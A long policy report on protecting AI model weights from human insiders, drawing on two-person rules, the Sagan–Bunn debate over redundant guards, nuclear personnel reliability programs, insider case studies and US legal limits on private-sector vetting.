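Thieves can also force honest people to cooperate. In 2004, robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers were needed to open the vault. The robbers held both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Choosing approvers at random when each request is made makes this kind of crime harder, because the thieves cannot know in advance whose family to threaten.

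In a crime database cited by Bunn and Sagan, about 10% of the cases were conspiracies among insiders. This suggests that a rule against acting alone would block many thefts. But the share of conspiracies could be higher at places with a two-person rule, since a thief there must find a partner.

### Sagan's argument against adding more people

Even if one approver makes theft harder, requiring three or four may not make it harder still. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the extra guards American officials were adding at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure.

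Part of his argument concerns common-mode failures, in which one fault disables everything at once. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each added guard is another person who might help an attacker. An AI lab could create a common-mode failure by relying on one AI model to review code. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. If a lab replaced the human reviewer with such a model, an insider who learned what the model misses could exploit the same gap repeatedly.

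Sagan also warned that people often shirk when they believe someone else will do the job. The last row of the table shows how this could affect dual authorization. A second approver would cut the thief's chance from 30% to 9% if both were as careful as a single approver. But if each relied on the other and signed 55% of requests unread, the chance would return to 30%, and the second approver would add work without reducing the risk.

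Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. A lab might give many more employees access to the weights because it trusts the approval system to catch any misuse.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he pointed out that a larger force can put two people on every critical task, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. One traitor among five guards could decide a battle with three attackers, but one among 20 probably could not. Bunn also added to Sagan's case, noting that hurried hiring can weaken background checks and longer shifts can exhaust guards.

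Bunn's strongest objection was that there was no public data on how large the effects are. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's example, and its effectiveness declined only slowly as it grew. With a 5% reduction, the force became almost completely effective and stayed that way over the range Bunn plotted.

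Engineers have reached a similar middle position about backup parts. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, explain that a second component usually reduces the risk of failure, but halves it only if the two components fail independently, which they rarely do. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

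*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported part of Sagan's argument with a computer simulation of a security force that keeps hiring whenever people feel unsafe. Security first improved, then fell as more infiltrators got in. Shirking within the force wasted effort and let infiltrators do more damage. Overcompensation did not reduce security on its own, but it made the system more vulnerable to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, so the results show that the argument is consistent but are not evidence that real guard forces behave this way.

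Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn had shown them both how little good evidence there was on insiders, according to a transcript of *Insider Threats* (2017), a CISAC panel at Stanford. They then collected the cases in their guide.

Sagan's objections apply more strongly to a third or fourth approver than to the second, because requiring a second person means that nobody can take the weights alone, while each further approver helps only if that person checks the request. A lab can measure how much an added approver helps more easily than a nuclear plant can test its guards against real attackers. It could ask trusted employees to file requests that approvers ought to reject, and compare how many get through with one approver and with two.

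## Personnel reliability programs for nuclear weapons and materials

A two-person rule works only if both people are sober, alert and of sound judgment. The US government runs personnel reliability programs to check this for people who work with nuclear weapons or the materials for making them. Officials certify workers before they start, observe them on the job, and remove them, often temporarily, when their health, conduct or judgment is in doubt.

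Reliability is different from loyalty. Ana Montes, the Cuban agent at the DIA, was disloyal but dependable enough to become its leading analyst on Cuba. A missile officer who drinks before a shift is unreliable but may be completely loyal. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a guide for workers in its Human Reliability Program, defines reliability as the ability to follow security and safety requirements. Dumas (2001) attributes serious reliability problems in nuclear forces to boredom, routine, isolation, long periods of high stress, drinking and drugs. Many of these start after someone takes the job, so a background investigation cannot find them. People can recover from most of them, so the programs also need a way to return people to duty.

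An AI lab needs reliable people too, since exhausted approvers are more likely to sign requests for model weights unread.

### The military program

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, makes commanders accountable for deciding who is fit for nuclear duty. A certifying official in each unit judges each person, and a more senior reviewing official oversees the program.

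The manual divides jobs by what the person could do to a weapon. People with both access and technical knowledge, such as missile crews, hold "critical" positions and need Top Secret eligibility. People with access but no technical knowledge, such as crane operators, hold "controlled" positions and need Secret eligibility. Cooks and clerks without access are not in the program. Certifying officials review the list of positions every year and keep it as short as the mission allows.

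Before certifying a candidate, the official checks their clearance, reads their personnel file and interviews them. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and tell the official about anything that could affect reliability, but the official makes the decision. Candidates also take drug tests and must show that they can learn the job. They need sound judgment, emotional stability and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty." If the background investigation is unfinished, the official can grant interim certification, but two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team.

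After certification, officials and supervisors observe the person regularly. Everyone in the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. They also agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records, including records of what they do off duty. If someone works where officials rarely see them, the officials must compensate with measures such as extra interviews and drug tests.

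An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them from nuclear duties without starting to decertify them. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year. To decertify someone, the official must give written reasons, and the reviewing official must agree. Decertification goes on the person's permanent record, though the head of the service or agency can later reinstate them.

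Some findings require decertification, including drug dealing and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. The certifying official's "loss of confidence" in the person also requires it, so the official can act on a pattern of small worries without proving misconduct. A lab could give a manager the same discretion over access to its weights, but it would also need the second official, because a manager could use "loss of confidence" to punish a critic.

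### The Energy Department and civilian reactors

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with large quantities of weapons-usable material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* requires them to hold the department's highest clearance and be recertified every year. Each year a supervisor, a doctor, a manager and a security specialist review the worker. Officials must resolve any doubt against the worker.

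The HRP examines health more closely than the military program does. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, a psychologist interviews each worker every year and gives a written test every third year. Workers must immediately report any condition that needs medication or treatment and see the program's medical staff before returning from five or more days of sick leave. The program sends workers home for the day if their alcohol reading reaches 0.02, a quarter of the usual American legal limit for driving.

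Before adding a job to the HRP, managers must consider whether physical barriers or other controls could make certification unnecessary. An AI lab could likewise first use technical controls to limit access to the weights as much as possible, then vet the few people who still have it.

Civilian reactors are a closer model for a lab, because private companies own most of them and do the vetting themselves. The NRC's *Access Authorization* dates the main rule to 1991. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the company must get an applicant's consent, then check their identity, past jobs, credit, references and criminal record. Federal law gives the company access to FBI files for the criminal record check. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist oversees a standard personality test. Anyone who has a troubling score or is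 applying for a particularly sensitive job also has an interview.

The sensitive jobs include armed guards, reactor operators and the administrators of the plant's computer networks. The company rechecks these people's credit and criminal records every three years instead of every five, and repeats the psychological assessment every five years. The rule also covers anyone who could affect safety or security electronically, even from outside the plant. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be the engineers who run the systems that store the model weights.

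| | Military | Energy Department | Civilian reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Certifying official in the unit | Department manager | Company's reviewing official |
| Psychological evaluation | If records or behavior raise concern | Interview yearly, test every third year | Test before access, repeated for sensitive jobs |
| Random testing | Drugs, as each service decides | Drugs and alcohol, everyone at least yearly | Drugs and alcohol, at a yearly rate of at least 50% |
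| Challenging a removal | Review by a senior official | Written appeal or hearing | Independent review within the company |

Reactor companies also share information about workers whose access they have denied or ended for cause. Another plant cannot let such a person in, even with an escort, until it has completed its own full review. AI labs have no such arrangement, so a lab could hire a researcher without learning that another lab had dismissed them for mishandling secrets.

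### What the removal figures show

The best public figures on the military program are old. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) counts removals from the program between 1975 and 1990, using Pentagon reports.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
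| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Officials decertified about 66,000 people over the 16 years. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the cases, and mental, physical or character traits for 20%. Another 16% involved courts-martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law, and 15% involved poor attitude. Alcohol and negligence made up the rest.

These reasons show how much a reliability program differs from a clearance system. Clearance adjudicators rarely refuse anyone on psychological grounds alone, but commanders removed some 13,400 people for traits, not limited to mental illness, that they thought made a person unreliable.

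Abrams considered three explanations for the falling rate. Monitoring could have grown lax, but Abrams found no evidence for this. Initial screening could have improved. The third explanation was that the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. This seems to have been the most important factor, because removals for drugs fell sharply while removals for alcohol rose.

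The 1990 figure counts people whom officials found and removed, some of them only for poor motivation. It gives little indication of how many unreliable people remained, so it does not support Abrams's further inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time.

Two units can have the same removal rate but very different numbers of unreliable people still at work. Suppose each unit has 1,000 people and removes 40 unreliable ones in a year, a rate of 4%. If the first unit started with 50 unreliable people, 10 remain. If the second chose its people badly and started with 100, 60 remain.

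Random tests can help tell these situations apart, because they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. *Performance Monitoring Program* (Condon, Mirick and colleagues, 2022) analyzed drug and alcohol tests at American nuclear sites from 2016 to 2019, counting positive results, refusals and attempts to cheat as violations. At most of the sites, about 1% of random tests on the companies' own employees found a violation, compared with 2% to 4% for contractors.

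Applicants had higher violation rates than people who already had access, which suggests that screening kept some drug users out. The true difference may be larger, because applicants usually know a test is coming. But sites with more violations among applicants also tended to have more among workers, so screening did not fully make up for a weak pool of applicants.

Cheating makes the results less certain. Condon and colleagues counted about 300 attempts a year to avoid or falsify a test, roughly a quarter of all violations. Contractors tried to cheat about 16 times as often per test as employees did. These figures include only the attempts that someone caught. Workers can also go untested by chance. At a site that randomly tests exactly half its people each year, one in eight would go three years without a test.

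*Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath 2024) found that reactor workers and transportation workers had similar rates of positive drug tests. The more thorough vetting of reactor workers therefore does not seem to lead to much less drug use, although the jobs differ and vetting has other purposes.

An AI lab would learn more about who might steal its weights from random checks of work than from random drug tests, which would reveal little. Each month, the lab could pick a random sample of approved access requests and investigate each one fully, whether or not it looked suspicious. The share of bad approvals would show how many problems the lab's usual monitoring was missing.

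### Bangor and the anthrax letters

Colleagues' reports are supposed to catch what records miss, but they did not at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine who guarded nuclear weapons there killed himself in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked about suicide, hurt himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it.

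A year later, according to the official account, a missile technician from one of the base's submarines shot and killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then killed himself. The Navy learned afterward that people had known he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had heard none of it. Another technician murdered an elderly couple in 1989, but the Navy reportedly found no problems in his screening records. All three men were certified under the reliability program. The first two cases were failures of reporting, but in the third, colleagues may have had nothing to report.

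Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had a longer psychiatric history. In fall 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him with the attacks. The Justice Department and the FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

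No court tested that conclusion. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from a flask that Ivins controlled, but did not prove it. GAO later found weaknesses in how the FBI validated its genetic tests. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory before the mailings.

The Army's handling of Ivins was a failure even if he was innocent. He had stalked members of a college sorority and broken into two of its houses, and in 2000 he told a counselor about a plan to poison someone. A court let a panel of psychiatrists and other experts see his sealed records, and in 2011 the panel reported that his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. The Army could have learned much of this history by following up on what was in his medical files, but he kept his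 access for years after the attacks. The panel knew the FBI had accused him, which probably made the warning signs look clearer than they had at the time.

### Malmstrom and F.E. Warren

Colleagues also fail to report misconduct when they are involved in it. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test, some by texting each other answers. Investigators found the messages while looking into drug possession. Within weeks they had implicated 92 officers, nearly half the base's launch crews, who had either cheated or known about the cheating and not reported it.

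The officers needed 90% to pass, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so many officers felt they had to get 100%. The Air Force removed nine commanders from their posts. A program that judges people one at a time is poorly suited to this problem, because cheating was normal in the group and anyone who reported it would have turned in half of their friends. AI labs could create similar pressure if they reward teams only for speed, and skipping a security step might become normal.

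Boredom may have contributed to other problems in the missile force. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that repetitive duties can make people less vigilant. It cites several American misconduct cases from 2013, including that of an officer caught sleeping with a door open, against the rules.

In March 2016 the Air Force announced a drug investigation of 14 airmen at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which operates nuclear missiles. Court-martial records later showed that some of the base's security troops had been using and distributing LSD off duty. One admitted that he could not have responded to an emergency while on the drug. Courts-martial convicted six airmen of using or distributing LSD.

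The Defense Department's manual permanently disqualifies anyone who has used a drug that could cause flashbacks, such as LSD, although the services may write separate standards for guards. But the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its routine drug tests in 2006 because hardly anyone tested positive. Investigators learned of the drug ring from a careless social media post.

### Sabotage at Doel 4

On August 5, 2014, someone at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear reactor opened a valve and drained about 65,000 liters of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The turbine overheated and suffered severe damage, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation escaped. Investigators concluded that an insider had done it on purpose, but they have never publicly identified a culprit.

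Investigators learned that a former contractor at Doel, who had passed a background check, had left to fight with jihadists in Syria in 2012. He reportedly died there before the sabotage, which would rule him out. Because nobody has identified the culprit, we don't know whether the motive was anger at the company, ideology or something else, or whether better screening would have helped. The plant's owner added cameras and required people to enter some areas in pairs, measures that don't depend on knowing the motive.

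### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan collected cases like these to warn managers against comforting assumptions. One is that serious insider threats exist only in other organizations. This is especially tempting for organizations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite, as intelligence agencies do and AI labs might. Another is that a background check is enough to establish that someone can be trusted.

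They also warn against assuming that someone will act on obvious warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plents between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access, though not to the most vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. In 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda, and he then allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape.

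The case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, shows why such silence can be convenient. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining him would look like discrimination. His supervisors also knew he would soon transfer. They gave him good reviews despite his poor work, a practice soldiers call "packaged for export." Each base kept more candid files, but the Army destroyed them when he moved. A lab manager does the same thing by giving a troubling employee a glowing reference or quietly moving them to another team.

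Several of the lessons concern what insiders know. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors on Thursdays because work next door kept triggering it, so every employee knew which day to choose for a theft. Researchers who tested 120 types of security seal defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise managers to use several layers of protection and to ask inventive people to look for ways around them.

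Bunn and Sagan's most practical advice is to reduce employees' resentment, which they think employers can do cheaply by acting on complaints, recognizing good work and dealing with bullying managers. In a study of people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems, 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

The same study found that 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. But the researchers studied only saboteurs, so they could not measure how often employees who worry their colleagues go on to commit sabotage. Many harmless employees also have disputes and behave oddly.

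### Hiding illness to keep a job

Reliability programs depend on people admitting their problems, but people who do so can lose work they value. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately crashed a passenger jet in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Doctors had declared him unfit for work, and he had hidden this from the airline. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his license and his income.

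The nuclear programs have some protections against this. According to the Department of Energy, removing someone from HRP duties does not by itself justify cutting their pay or benefits. Military officials can suspend people without decertifying them, and people with alcohol problems can return after treatment and a year of follow-up care. A service member who reports a sexual assault confidentially can tell the program's doctor about anything that might affect their work. The doctor can then recommend a suspension without telling the commander about the assault.

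Other rules, however, may discourage workers from seeking care. HRP workers must report every condition that needs treatment, and officials who are unsure whether someone is fit must decide against them. Someone who has never seen a doctor about their depression has no diagnosis to report. A strict program may therefore have fewer problems on record than a lenient one, even though its officials know less about their workers.

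A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 people in an organization develop serious problems in a year, and colleagues notice the problems of 30% of those who don't come forward. If asking for help means a few weeks of other work at full pay, perhaps 80 come forward, colleagues notice six of the rest, and 14 remain hidden. If asking for help usually ends a career, perhaps 20 come forward, colleagues notice 24, and 56 remain hidden. The harsher policy leaves four times as many people with hidden problems in sensitive jobs. Colleagues might also report less under the harsher policy, which would widen the gap.

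American disability law limits what employers may ask about health, so a lab could not simply copy the HRP's medical examinations, but it could copy the arrangement for confidential reports. An outside clinician could see employees who have access to the weights and tell the lab only that someone needs a break from that duty. The lab could also rotate people off the duty every few months, so that nobody would assume a colleague who stepped away was ill.

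### The Air Force's reforms

After the Malmstrom scandal, the Air Force made the monthly tests pass-fail so that commanders could no longer rank officers by their scores. It also offered missile crews extra pay and spent more on equipment and living conditions. These changes addressed the reasons officers had cheated and their low morale, which punishment alone would not have done.

Reviews that the defense secretary ordered in 2014 also criticized the reliability program itself. Inspectors had been checking records for small errors, and commanders had responded by adding paperwork. The manual that took effect in January 2015 describes reliability as "the commander's program" and forbids the services from adding their own requirements. A later edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, aims to simplify decisions for certifying officials and asks commanders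 to tell headquarters if any rule prevents them from taking care of their people.

There is little public evidence on whether the reforms worked. The drug ring at F.E. Warren came to light two years after the reforms began, although one case at one base is weak evidence about the whole force. The services must still report decertifications and their causes to the Pentagon every year, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish the figures. Even if it did, a fall in decertifications could mean either that people were healthier or that commanders under less pressure from inspectors were overlooking more problems.

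The longer record looks better. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) points out that despite accidents and close calls, no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and nobody has launched one without authorization. Reliability programs may have contributed to this record, but so did coded locks, two-person control and luck.

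## Which parts of government vetting need legal powers that a company lacks

Reliability programs depend on law as well as on good management. Nuclear workers take psychological and drug tests because regulations require them, and anyone who lies to a federal investigator can go to prison. A private AI lab has weaker versions of some of these powers and lacks the others. It is unclear how much this matters. *Open Questions*, a page from a draft security standard for labs aiming at SL5, lists as unresolved whether companies can vet staff well enough alone or need the government to take part.

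### Criminal records

Federal investigators can get criminal records from almost any police force or court in the country. The U.S. Code's *Access to criminal history records for national security and other purposes* requires state and local agencies to give them a person's arrests, charges and sentences, including some sealed records. This requirement overrides state law, but the person must first consent in writing. Congress added the sealed records in 2015, two years after the Navy Yard shooting. The requirement may still not cover full police reports, such as the Seattle report on the Navy Yard gunman, Aaron Alexis, which investigators never obtained.

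A private employer can search the FBI's files only if a specific statute allows it. Employers without such a statute buy commercial checks, which search by name and other personal details instead of fingerprints. *The Attorney General's Report on Criminal History Background Checks* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006) explains that these checks can attach a stranger's record to someone with a common name, or miss the record of someone who gives a false name. Commercial databases also lack records from states and agencies that do not share them.

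The FBI's files were also incomplete. In 2006 about half did not show how the case ended, so an employer could see an arrest without learning that a court had acquitted the person. A lab probably loses little by relying on commercial checks, because a foreign intelligence service would avoid sending an applicant with a criminal record.

### Intelligence files and allied governments

Intelligence files would be more useful to a lab. Unlike a private employer, a federal agency can find out whether American intelligence already knows of an applicant, and can ask an allied government about years the applicant spent abroad.

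In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) pointed out that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee is also paid by a program linked to China's military. Lyons spent a career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. He asked Congress to require organizations backed by foreign states to disclose that backing in a public register, and to make it a crime to knowingly take money from groups the government designates as fronts for economic espionage.

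Without such laws, a lab can still ask applicants about outside income and search foreign company registers, patents and news. A search in Chinese might have found Linwei Ding's company, which he promoted at a conference in Beijing. Such a search would not find someone whom a foreign intelligence service had secretly recruited. Government files may not reveal such a person either, as the case of Ana Montes shows, but they give investigators a chance of detection that a lab doesn't have.

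### Lying to an investigator or an employer

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, anyone who knowingly lies to the federal government about something relevant to its decision can get up to five years in prison. This covers answers on the SF-86, so prosecutors can charge an applicant who hid a foreign contact without proving espionage.

Lying to a private employer is not usually a crime in itself. The employer can withdraw an offer, dismiss the person or sometimes sue. These penalties may deter an applicant who wants a career at the lab, but they do little to deter someone sent by a foreign government that will bring them home if the lab discovers the lie.

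A lab can partly make up for this by calling the FBI early. Ding risked only his job when he assured a Google investigator that he did not intend to leave, but telling an FBI agent the same thing could have been a separate crime.

### The polygraph ban

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act has barred most private employers from giving lie detector tests since December 27, 1988, according to the eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*. The Act exempts federal, state and local governments. Federal agencies can also test employees of some contractors, including Defense Department contractors, for counterintelligence purposes. But the contractors cannot give the tests themselves, according to the eCFR's *Subpart B—Exemptions*.

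A lab may ask an employee to take a polygraph only while it investigates a specific loss, such as a stolen trade secret. The employee must have had access to what was lost, and the lab must have reasonable grounds to suspect them. At least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays, the lab must give the employee a signed statement describing the loss and the reasons for suspicion. State law may be stricter.

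Access alone does not normally count as grounds for suspicion. If only 20 people could have taken a leaked file, a government agency could polygraph all of them, but a lab would first need evidence against a particular person, such as a colleague's report or a contradiction in the person's story. The law therefore bars a lab from using the polygraph in one of the few situations where it might help, when the list of suspects is short but there is no evidence yet against any one of them.

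Security companies have more freedom to use polygraph tests. A firm that earns at least half its revenue from guards, alarms or armored cars may test applicants for jobs protecting trade secrets or research data. Under the regulations, for example, the firm could test a guard for a restricted office that contains only research data, but not a guard for the same building's front entrance. A lab cannot test guards it employs directly, but it could hire guards through a security company that tests them.

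Since a sensitive polygraph would flag hundreds of innocent people at a large lab, the ban on routine screening costs labs little.

### Questions about health

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what an employer can ask about health, depending on when it asks. According to the *ADA Enforcement Guidance* from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, an employer must make a conditional job offer before it asks about disabilities or requires a medical examination. The EEOC explained in a letter that the employer may then ask any such question, even one unrelated to the job, as long as it treats everyone entering that type of job the same way.

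The rules become stricter once the person starts work. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees*, medical questions must then be "job-related and consistent with business necessity."

A lab could have a psychologist interview everyone it hires to manage the systems that store model weights. It could not reject someone just for having a diagnosis, and it would find it hard to justify repeating the interview every year, as the Energy Department does for its nuclear workers. Reactor companies can retest their staff because a federal regulation requires it, but no such regulation exists for AI labs.

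The lost information would probably do little to help find spies, since even clearance adjudicators rarely refuse anyone on psychological grounds alone. It matters more for judging whether staff are reliable, but managers can respond to missed shifts, drunkenness or careless approvals without asking for a diagnosis.

### Nationality and relatives abroad

The government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and it can deny one because an applicant has close relatives in a hostile country. A private employer has much less freedom to select people on these grounds.

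Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating based on national origin. Its national security exception lets an employer turn down someone who does not meet a security requirement that a federal statute or executive order sets for the job. A lab could use the exception for a job that legally requires a clearance, but not to enforce its own security rules.

Immigration law separately bars most employers from favoring citizens over refugees and most permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. This protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, but a lab that rejected only Chinese visa holders would still risk a claim of national origin discrimination.

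AI labs are under political pressure to look at their employees' nationality. In April 2026, senators asked nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, how many Chinese nationals they employ, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked how the companies vet and monitor people with privileged access. Counting Chinese nationals is legally much safer for a company than moving them off sensitive work because of their nationality.

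A lab could instead ask everyone in a sensitive job about their foreign ties. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites the rules for exporting military technology as a model. Under one provision, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. Companies can screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens.

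Such a policy would still affect immigrants most, because they are more likely to have family and business abroad. If employees challenged it, the lab would have to show that the policy served a real business need. But the lab would be judging people on things they can explain, and the policy would apply equally to an American-born engineer with an undisclosed job in Beijing.

### Limits on court review

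Thomas Egan worked at a naval facility in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Because every position there was sensitive, he lost his job.

Egan appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to deny his clearance. The board could check only that the job required a clearance, that the Navy had denied it and that officials had followed the proper procedure. The justices wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance. They also quoted an earlier ruling that called these decisions "an inexact science at best," and took this as a reason to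 leave them to the agencies.

Courts have since applied the ruling to their own review as well as the board's. Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) argues that officials often read the ruling too broadly, since the case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes continuing confusion about whether judges can hear a claim that a clearance denial was unconstitutional discrimination.

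A company has no such protection from the courts. A researcher who loses access or a job can sue for discrimination or retaliation, and a judge can order the company to hand over its evidence. Lawsuits can also expose secrets. Lyons cites a patent case in which a federal court ordered Micron, an American chipmaker, to give 73 pages of source code to a Chinese state-owned rival.

In other ways, a lab has more freedom than the Navy did. Most American employees work "at will," so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. The Navy gave Egan written reasons, a chance to reply and an internal appeal. A lab could suspend a researcher's access immediately without offering any of these.

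### Penalties for disclosing secrets

The Espionage Act protects information about national defense, while the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects companies' trade secrets. Each contains several crimes.

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing defense information (18 U.S.C. § 793) | The person willfully gave it to someone not entitled to it | 10 years |
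| Giving defense information to a foreign government (§ 794) | The person meant to harm the United States or help the foreign country, or had reason to believe this would happen | Life, or death in some cases |
| Economic espionage (§ 1831) | The person stole a trade secret, meaning or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | The person stole it for someone else's economic benefit, meaning or knowing that it would harm the owner | 10 years |

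Theft of a lab's secrets usually falls under the two trade secret crimes. The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produced for it, so a company's own model weights would not normally qualify.

The difference can be large. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who posted intelligence documents online, received 15 years in prison. No foreign government had recruited him, and prosecutors did not have to show that he was working for anyone. Ding received less than a year after the judge overturned his economic espionage convictions for lack of proof that he meant to benefit China's government. Teixeira would probably have received the longer sentence under any law, because his leak exposed wartime intelligence.

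Trade secret law also works poorly against someone who leaks on principle. A researcher who published a model's weights for free could argue that they did not intend anyone to benefit economically. Federal law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. A lab should want to keep that protection, because an employee with a safe way to report a danger has less reason to publish the weights.

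Lyons told the Senate that the Justice Department prosecutes only 10 to 20 cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act, though he believes there are thousands of incidents. The second figure is a guess, because nobody can count thefts that companies never discover or report. He said companies stay silent for several reasons, including the cost of helping with a long investigation, the fear of losing access to the Chinese market and the effect on their share price. In one case, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC paid a $60 million fine over technology stolen from Micron, which put its losses at up to $8.75 billion.

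A lab can sue a former employee itself, but it may never collect damages from someone who has moved to China. California courts also refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements, so a lab in that state, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, usually cannot stop a researcher from joining a rival, only from taking or disclosing its secrets.

### California and Illinois privacy law

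State laws also restrict checks that a company could otherwise do without government help. One of the strictest is California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation and way of life.

Before ordering a report, the employer must describe the investigation in a separate document and get the person's written consent. The form must include a box to request a copy, which the employer then has to send within three business days of receiving the report, according to FindLaw. The outside firm must also follow rules that would frustrate a clearance investigator. Under the version of the law in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), it must:

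- leave out most negative information more than seven years old, unless a regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for it
- try to confirm anything negative that a neighbor or friend says, unless that person is the best possible source
- reinvestigate, free of charge, any item the person disputes

An employer that breaks the law may owe the greater of $10,000 or the person's actual losses, plus punitive damages, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers.

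Lyons argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking applicants for foreign influence, because it lets applicants see the resulting report, and nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes. A planted applicant who read the report would learn what the lab had found and what it had missed. Lyons asked Congress to override the law.

But ICRAA restricts employers less than the testimony suggests. Its disclosure and consent rules do not apply when an employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing, and the outside firm does not normally have to reveal its sources unless there is a lawsuit. A lab that uses its own investigators appears to have fewer duties under the act. It must share copies of public records, such as arrests and court judgments, within seven days, but FindLaw reproduces an exception that lets it wait until an investigation of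 suspected misconduct ends. ICRAA therefore mainly prevents a lab from having an outside firm screen everyone in secret.

An in-house team must still follow California's main privacy act, which has fully covered employees and job applicants since 2023. Companies must tell people what data they collect and why, and must not collect more than they reasonably need. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, which might include parts of a security file. These rules allow a lab to monitor work computers, but it should expect to explain the monitoring to its staff.

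A separate Illinois law on biometric data requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprints, voiceprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 if the company breaks the rules carelessly or $5,000 if it does so deliberately. The law affects labs that use fingerprint readers or facial recognition to control access to their buildings. The SL5 draft lists monitoring in both states as an open question.

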